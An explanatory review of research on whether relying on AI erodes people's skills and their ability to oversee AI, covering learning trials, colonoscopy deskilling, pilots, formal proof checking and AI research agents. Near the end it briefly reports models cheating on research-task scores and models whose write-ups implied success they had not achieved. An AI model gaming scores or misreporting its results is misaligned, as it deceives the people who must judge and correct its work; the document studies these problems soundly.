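Scores varied widely among the AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted people into six patterns of use. Four people who delegated all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to debug their code averaged 24%. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked the AI only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%.

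The 12 people in the three better patterns averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers without AI, and the 12 in the other three averaged about 33%. The gap suggests that how people use AI matters a lot, but the evidence is limited because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. An engineer who asks how the code works may be more curious or more able, and might have scored well regardless.

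Reading an AI summary may also teach less than looking things up. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. People learned about a topic from either a chatbot's synthesis or ordinary web links, then did a task such as writing advice for a friend. Those who read the synthesis developed shallower knowledge, even when both sources contained the same core facts. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who did not know the advice's source rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful and less informative, according to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians.

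Melumad and Yun's explanation is that web searchers have to find and combine several sources, while a chatbot combines them for its users. However, advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, and PsyPost notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone with a stake in the answer might read a summary more carefully. Still, the chatbot users did worse than people who skimmed web pages, which isn't usually considered a deep way to learn.

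Other trials have found losses after a longer delay or in a larger group. Fan cites one by Barcaui in which 120 participants took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restriction scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later worked without it, enough to move an average person from the middle of the group to about the 34th percentile. Most of the loss was among participants who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

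### Trials in which AI users learned more

There is also evidence that using AI can help people learn. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had used an assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text did well only while they had access to it.

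In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, also described by Fan, 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy. Reversing the usual roles, the AI only assessed their attempts and suggested improvements, so the participants did all the practice themselves. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in this literature.

*Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test a day later than people who practised without it. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI must leave the work to the learner. The AI users may have improved more because the AI's draft served as a worked example. Someone who has never seen a good example of the kind of writing required may learn more from reading one than from struggling to write one.

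Reviews that pool many trials mostly report benefits. *The calculator analogy*, an article on how people should use language models, cites four such reviews from 2025, all of which found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But reviews that separate work done with AI from later work without it reach more cautious conclusions, which Fan quotes as "short-term boost, uncertain transfer". A review of 56 studies found that only 21% had enough participants to detect an effect reliably.

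An average can also hide opposite results. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of AI learning aids, with 955 students in total, and found an average knowledge gain of 0.53 standard deviations. But the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from −0.81, a serious harm, to 1.88, a very large benefit. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular school should expect.

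### What call-centre agents and chess players kept

The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company. The agents received an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Brookings reports that the productivity of novice and less skilled agents rose by 34%, while that of the most experienced agents barely changed. These figures measure performance with the tool, but its occasional outages also showed how agents performed without it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that during the outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

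The agents had apparently learned from the suggestions, perhaps because of how they used them. According to lecture notes on the study, *Generative AI at work*, an agent could send the suggested reply, edit it, or ignore it and write another. An agent who decided whether a suggestion fitted and then saw how the customer responded was studying a worked example with immediate feedback, perhaps dozens of times a day.

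In a study by Kanazawa and colleagues, which Yao also cites, however, AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A driver can follow a route without considering why it is a good one.

Chess offers longer-term evidence, because players have trained with computers for decades but cannot use them in tournaments. Gaessler and Piezunka, in a 2023 study that Yao summarises, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Between otherwise equal players, an 11-point edge is small, raising the expected score from 50% to about 51.6%, though five years of such gains would raise it to about 58%. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level did not improve.

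Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, not the player, who still has to find every move. A coding assistant can write the code for the programmer. The chess result therefore shows that people can learn a great deal with a machine much stronger than they are, at least when they still find the moves themselves.

### The patent lawyers

Most trials study people who are new to a subject. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers with a wide range of experience, at 11 American firms. Two thirds of them got a Google assistant for drafting patents, and the other third went without it until the study ended.

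The lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' notes after 10 days and again after 90. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years in practice, improved more than senior ones.

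At the end, everyone reviewed and corrected patent text without AI, a task much closer to oversight than drafting is. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak ones among them than among juniors without AI.

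Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" were able to improve their underlying skills. On this account, a senior lawyer compares the AI's draft with her own idea of what the claims should cover and learns from each difference. A junior has no such idea yet and may simply accept the draft. The split among juniors would then arise because some use the tool to learn faster and others use it instead of learning.

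The finding about seniors is firmer than the one about juniors. Only 24 juniors completed the review task, and only seven of them had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two junior groups' averages is uncertain by about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the trial detecting it. The split in the juniors' scores is interesting but needs to be replicated.

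Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not finish, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Google also ran and paid for the trial, employed six of its seven authors, and was a client of the firms. The blind grading gives some protection against bias, and the result about juniors is unfavorable to a company that sells AI tools.

### Substitute and complement use

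These results suggest that the same tool can have opposite effects, depending on whether people use it as a substitute for practice or as a complement to it. Yao expresses the idea in a small model:

z = L(e, a), where L(0, a) = 0

Here z is a person's skill without AI, e is the effort she puts into practice, and a is how much she uses AI. The condition on the right means that someone who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI she uses. Yao also assumes that a person who practises learns more from each hour with AI than without it. Under these assumptions, AI can reduce learning only by leading people to practise less. Acemoglu and colleagues built this response into their model of knowledge collapse.

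Both kinds of user can produce the same work. To tell them apart, Yao studied 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. All of them used Codeforces, a website where people practise on programming problems and enter contests that determine a rating much like a chess rating. Nobody supervises the site, and people can use AI there as they please. Some of the programmers also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants have to qualify for these finals, which are normally held in person, under supervision and without AI.

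Yao could not see who used AI, so Yao inferred it from practice records. A programmer who writes her own code usually submits it, fails, finds the bug and tries again. One who submits AI-written code will often pass at the first attempt, and if the code fails, she may be unable to fix it quickly because she did not write it. Yao combined three measures into a "signature" of AI use: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure. The signature is meant to measure how much a person relies on AI, but it can't show whether the AI replaces her practice or supports it.

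Among 5,283 active programmers on the open site who had not reached either final, those with a stronger signature tended to improve more slowly. The average rating gain was about 300 points, and a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller. The relationship was close to zero for people who started competing before 2019 and strongest for those who started after mid-2021, when AI coding tools were becoming available. Yao found no clear relationship among the 1,407 programmers who had reached a final.

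The correlation was reversed within the collegiate contest. Among finalists who had started competing in the AI era, those whose practice had moved further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems. One standard deviation of movement was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice, because they never build the skill to qualify. Those who remain mostly use AI to practise better. The open site includes both groups, and those who let AI do their practice lower the average.

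This account fits both results, but the study does not show that AI caused either of them. The signature did not jump when ChatGPT appeared. Programmers who started before any of these tools existed behaved much like later entrants at the same career stage. The difference between the newest and oldest entrants was also greatest on fairly hard problems, where the AI of the time was weakest, and absent on the easiest. Pasting in AI solutions would more likely have produced the opposite pattern. Something else, such as a gradual change in how people practise, may have produced much of the signature.

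The comparison between open practice and the finals is also less direct than it appears, because the open-site result is about how strong a person's signature is and the finals result is about how much it has changed. Change in the signature predicted nothing on the open site. The finals result is based on only 67 contestants from the AI era, whose scores are for teams of three. When Yao included less active users, a stronger signature predicted smaller gains even among people who had reached a final. Yao calls the contrast suggestive, which seems right.

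Even at face value, the loss on the open site is small, about 6% of the average gain. The true loss may be larger, because AI could also have raised some people's ratings in the unsupervised contests. The study covers a longer period than the trials. It follows people through years of practice that mattered to them, and some of them through a contest where AI could not help.

### What decides whether people learn

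In most of these studies, the people who learned had done the hard part of the task themselves. Pupils who got hints had to find the solution, and engineers who asked about concepts had to write the code. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) likewise found that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance and in ways that bypass the struggle that builds skills.

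Researchers have not tested this explanation directly, because they can assign a tool but cannot control how people think while using it. Fan points out that one student can click through hints without thinking, while another can study a complete solution line by line. The trials show that a tool's design affects learning. They make it likely, but do not prove, that the design does this by changing how much of the thinking is left to the user.

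More effort does not always help, because learners may know too little to make progress. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received either specific advice on their work or questions meant to make them reflect. Those who got specific advice were far more likely to revise, because novices often could not act on the questions.

That makes prior skill important, but the studies differ on whether more or less skilled people gain more. Among the patent lawyers, the senior ones gained most, while among the chess players and call-centre agents, the weaker ones did. The task may explain some of this difference. A novice agent can copy a good reply and see at once that it works. A junior lawyer who copies a badly drafted claim may not discover the problem for years, so she needs to know already what a good claim looks like. If that is right, beginners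 are most at risk in fields where feedback is slow, and oversight is also difficult in those fields.

A third influence is whether people expect to perform without AI. A chess player knows she can't use a computer during a game, so she has a reason to practise in a way that builds her own skill. In Yao's model, a contest without AI has the same effect on anyone who values a place in the final enough to work for it. But expecting a test isn't always enough. Shen and Tamkin told their engineers that a quiz would follow, but also encouraged them to work as fast as they could, and many still let the AI write the code. Most workplaces put people under similar time pressure and don't quiz them afterwards.

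All the trials were short compared with the time it takes to become an expert. Shen and Tamkin's session lasted little more than an hour, the Turkish pupils had four lessons, and the lawyers had three months. Autor and colleagues count a lawyer as senior after seven years, so their trial covered less than 4% of that time.

Over such a period, a small early loss could grow if each skipped exercise made the next one harder and more tempting to skip. It could also disappear if people picked up what they had missed as soon as their work required it, as many do with skills they neglected at school. AI might also let beginners attempt harder problems sooner, which would not show up in a trial that gives everyone the same exercises. The tools have also changed since the Turkish pupils used GPT-4, which made mistakes that a careful pupil could catch. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so they will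 mislead pupils less often but also give them less reason to check.

Fan proposes following people for longer. The study would link records of their AI use, with their consent, to regular tests without AI, and would vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. It could show within a few years whether early losses persist. Finding out whether people who start their careers with AI become experts would take longer. The senior lawyers in the patent trial had been practising since 2018 or earlier, so they learned to draft before such tools existed. Their gains show how AI can help people who already have expertise, but not whether the juniors working beside them will reach the same level.

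## Do trained experts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

The senior patent lawyers became better at reviewing after three months with an AI assistant. But an expert who leaves part of a job to software may stop practising that part. The best-known evidence that this weakens a skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors who had started using AI became less likely to find precancerous growths on days without it.

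### The fall in detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late November and December 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, according to a random schedule. The main comparison was between examinations in the three months before the system arrived and examinations done without AI in the three months after.

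Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

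### What else changed that winter

The random schedule decided which days had AI, but every doctor in the study was exposed to it. Because no group kept working without AI, the study cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between autumn and winter. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

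Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired. That is possible, but the count of examinations includes only diagnostic ones. Screening had stopped for most of the later period, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count did.

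The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Statistical adjustment can't settle this, because the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

The study's other results are mixed evidence on whether the doctors lost skill or saw healthier patients. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that gap could be due to chance. Healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers, which would be unexpected if the patients were healthier. The missing growths were probably small ones, which are easier to overlook. This is uncertain, because the comparison includes only about 90 advanced adenomas.

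The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, the women performed about a quarter of the later examinations but account for about two thirds of the fall in detections. People with unusually high scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, even if nothing about them has changed. This might explain why the women, who started with the higher rate, fell further, but not why the average for all 19 doctors fell.

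Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may also search less thoroughly when working without AI. Detection would then fall even though the doctor could still recognise an adenoma as well as ever.

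In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading of the Polish study, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the bowel's blind spots and deciding which growths matter. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The study did not measure these other tasks, so we don't know whether the doctors got better at them.

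In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field now needs studies to determine whether the effect is real.

### Newer studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 5,013 colonoscopies.

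| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they stopped using it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they started. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

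The result for the experienced doctors is less reassuring than it seems. Allowing for chance, their true detection rate after AI could have been between about 23% and 31%, so the study only just rules out a fall as large as the Polish one. AI also did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI had no reason to stop searching for themselves. The study also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may account for most of the Polish fall.

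The timing may explain the different results. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors were no longer using it by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study is hard to reconcile with that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline across three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. But the study had no group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the three years could have hidden a small loss caused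 by AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the markers may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the difference probably came from unmeasured differences between the patients. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, matching the patients on recorded characteristics did not make the two groups alike, and the study's other comparisons should be read with caution too.

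The medical evidence therefore makes it plausible that doctors search less carefully when AI is temporarily unavailable, but it does not establish a lasting loss of skill. All three studies concern one visual task, in which software highlights something on a screen, so their results may not apply to a physician who has AI suggest a diagnosis.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

The evidence from aviation is older and comes from people who had relied on automation for much longer than three months. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, according to Gan and Gan's summary in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the weakened skills as keeping track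 of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and says that automation also made pilots' minds wander more.

This is consistent with wider research on forgetting. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review in which Arthur and colleagues found that people lose unused cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than unused physical skills.

The difference matters because overseeing an automated system is mostly thinking. A pilot has to notice that an instrument reading makes no sense and work out why before skill at the controls can help. An examiner who tested only how smoothly pilots fly by hand might conclude that they had lost little skill.

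Hand-flying also depends on practice, even if the skill fades less. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using the instruments to line the aircraft up with the runway. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. A veteran who has hardly flown by hand this year may therefore do worse than a much younger colleague who does it every week.

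The study did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so some of this relationship could exist because pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often. The aviation authorities take the risk seriously enough to require recent practice, as nuclear regulators do for reactor operators.

If AI affects other experts in the same way, long experience will protect them less than one might hope. A radiologist with 30 years of experience who has spent the last five approving AI reports has had little recent practice. The Polish doctors still examined many patients without AI during the three months, so they had much less opportunity to lose a skill than someone who hands over a task completely.

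### The accountants whose software disappeared

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had completely handed over tasks to an automated accounting system, which did not use AI in the modern sense. They had used it continuously for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Scientific American reports.

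A firm in this position is unlikely to notice the loss while the software works, because the accounts look the same whether or not the staff could have produced them. Clients have nothing to complain about, and managers have no reason to ask anyone to do the work by hand. The accountants may not know what they have forgotten until they try to work by hand again.

This case is better evidence of lost skill than the colonoscopy studies. A tired or inattentive accountant makes mistakes, but does not usually forget how to do a routine task. The skills had also gone unused for more than ten years, which makes real forgetting more plausible. However, this is a single case without a comparison group, and forgetting a procedure is different from losing the judgement to tell when accounts look wrong. Some people could relearn the forgotten steps in a few days.

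### The "paradox of supervision" at Anthropic

Software engineers may be the experts whose daily work AI has changed most. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about using its AI, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. One estimated that at least 70% of the job was now reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

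The resulting report describes a "paradox of supervision": supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. One employee worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about "my ability to safely use AI". A security engineer called one of Claude's proposed solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. Someone without the engineer's experience would probably have accepted it.

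Several people also described losing incidental learning, the knowledge that engineers pick up while looking for something else. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the whole system works in the process. Claude can take her straight to the fault, so she fixes it sooner but learns less about the rest of the system. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details when talking with colleagues, but now had to ask the AI.

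An engineer can lose familiarity with her own system while still knowing how to program. Software changes constantly, so even a highly skilled engineer has to keep learning how her system works. If she stops, she may still be able to find a fault in an unfamiliar program, given enough time, but fail to notice that a proposed change to her own system will break code in another file. Tests of general coding skill would not detect this loss.

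Other employees were not worried. One said they learned faster because they could try out ideas quickly. Another admitted to "for sure atrophying" as an engineer but expected the skills to return if they were ever needed. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will one day go back to the way it was. Some compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, which automatically handle details such as computer memory. Most engineers no longer understand those details well, and few miss the knowledge.

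Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many such complications without opening the abdomen.

These examples show that losing a skill can be harmless if the new technology also handles the problems people needed the old skill for. Programmers can ignore memory management because the tools that do it rarely make mistakes. Claude was not that reliable in 2025. More than half of Anthropic's staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to it. For the rest, they still needed to judge what it had done.

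The study recorded what people believed about their skills but did not test those skills. The pupils in the Turkish mathematics trial misjudged how much they had learned with AI, and the engineers may have misjudged their skills too, in either direction. The answers were not anonymous, and all the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues.

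The findings also predate several generations of AI. The best models the staff had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

### Lost skill, lower attention and automation bias

Experts can do worse after using AI for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Gan and Gan distinguish reviewers who have lost competence, reviewers who have not followed the current situation, and reviewers who defer to the automated aid. Those who have lost competence need practice, while those who have not followed the situation may only need to be more involved in the work. Deference is harder to correct, since neither training nor instructions have prevented automation bias, even among experts.

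Automation bias ordinarily means accepting a system's output too readily. It cannot explain the Polish result, although some commentators have used the term for it, because the AI was off and the doctors had no output to accept. They could have searched less carefully out of habit, but that would be a lapse of attention rather than automation bias.

Attention and effort can change much faster than skill. In the 1,222-participant experiments described earlier (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026), people who lost access to AI also gave up on arithmetic and reading problems more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic during a short experiment, so much of the drop in their performance must have come from reduced effort or patience. A fall in unaided performance soon after using AI is therefore weak evidence of lost skill.

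Repeated use may add to the effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues that tested people on new items immediately after they used AI. Their accuracy on these items declined over several weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline.

The three causes should produce different results if researchers test the same experts under different conditions:

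| Cause | AI off, ordinary work | AI off, warned and trying hard | AI on but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse | Worse | Worse, if the person can no longer recognise the error |
| Lower attention | Worse | About as good as before | Worse, if the person has stopped looking |
| Automation bias | No change | No change | Worse |

The second condition is the most informative. Suppose researchers had given the Polish doctors recorded examinations, told them that some contained adenomas, and asked them to find as many as they could. Doctors who had only become less attentive should have done as well as they would have before AI, while those who had lost skill would still have missed some. The recordings would also need to include healthy bowels to measure false alarms, because a doctor who marked every fold would find every adenoma.

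None of the studies of working experts has done all of this. The colonoscopy studies measured detection in ordinary work, the pilot studies did not randomly assign people to use more or less automation, and Anthropic only asked its staff for their opinions. Gan and Gan propose a study that would come closer. An organisation would introduce AI to different teams at randomly chosen times, record how much checking each person still did, and repeatedly test how well they detected errors without the usual automated check. Planting errors that the AI misses would also reveal automation bias.

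The patent trial already had two parts of this design, random assignment and a later test without AI. The gain among its senior lawyers is good evidence that experts don't necessarily lose skill within three months. But the trial can't show what happens to people who hand over a task for ten years, as the accountants did.

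## What must people know to set objectives for AI, judge its output and correct it?

Losing a skill endangers oversight only if overseers need that skill. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene in an AI system only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Oversight therefore fails if an expert isn't allowed to stop the system, or if the person who can stop it doesn't know when to.

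One person need not have all of this knowledge. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. Setting objectives, judging output and correcting it require different knowledge, and an organisation can have enough of one kind but not another.

### Specifying what the system should do

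On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading, but a computer can check every step because it is written in the language Lean.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of that statement. The computer can confirm that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns the equation

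aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

and rules out any solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless translation into Lean rules out solutions in *natural* numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the translated statement is false, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone restricted n to multiples of 4, the result would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat himself proved in the seventeenth century. The computer would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that "Fermat" had passed the check would wrongly believe that the full theorem had been proved.

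Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the code, several separate programs rechecked the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement. Software did nearly all of this, but experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Nobody had written the statement to suit this proof, because it was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, through work described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

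The people who vetted the statement had to know exactly what the conjecture claims and how Lean represents the objects in it. They did not have to understand the proof, and mathematicians had not yet explained its new ideas when the communities certified it. A little expert knowledge was enough to control a very large amount of AI work.

Most statements are harder to vet. Mathlib does not yet contain everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, and one attempt to state it in Lean requires more than 10,000 further lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the Lean version means. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully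 checked the most intricate of them. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof is evidence because a garbled classification would probably be false, but a statement that was too weak could also be proved.

OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code that autumn, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did. But it takes a mathematician to see that, in one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, while the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries.

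Mathematicians have far less time for this than AI has for writing proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

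Outside mathematics, people can seldom state an objective this exactly, so they usually rely on some measure of success instead. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight AI research tasks to test how well models design experiments, and they estimate that each took about 30 hours to design and implement. Each task needed a score that rises only when the research improves. They tried to break their own tasks, had an AI try as well, and hid the final test score from the models. Building these tasks required knowing how researchers fool themselves and how models cheat. Training draws on similar knowledge, because developers use example answers and grading criteria written by specialists. If a doctor writes criteria that reward reassurance over accuracy, the model will learn to favor reassurance too.

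Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the tasks, telling them that a score existed but not how it was calculated. The models' efficiency roughly halved. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that much of what looks like a model's own skill depends on someone telling it precisely what counts as success.

AI can also choose its own objectives. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that came up with research questions and turned each into a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. People still had some influence, because the one or two sentences they wrote to set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced.

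### Judging what it produces

A person can often tell that a mathematical proof is valid without being able to produce it. Most AI output can't be checked this way, so whoever judges it has to know what good work in the field looks like.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

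The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. Their mistakes were in the reasoning. One agent tried a few signals for detecting when a model's input data had changed and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a huge leap". He could say so confidently because he knew how many other signals there were to try.

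AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. But they listed the fatal ones, such as hand-picked test data, among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The authors added a sense of which faults mattered. It is unclear how well the AI reviewers could judge papers, because both of these were bad and a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right both times.

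Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But ordinary expert reviewers are a weak standard of comparison. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Conference reviewers are trained researchers, but they often don't specialize in the paper's specific question and may have only a few hours to review it. If researchers with general training in a field disagree this much about human work, an overseer with general training will probably struggle to judge AI work too.

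Judging is harder still when the AI's account of its work is misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Both models' write-ups implied success, but Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods.

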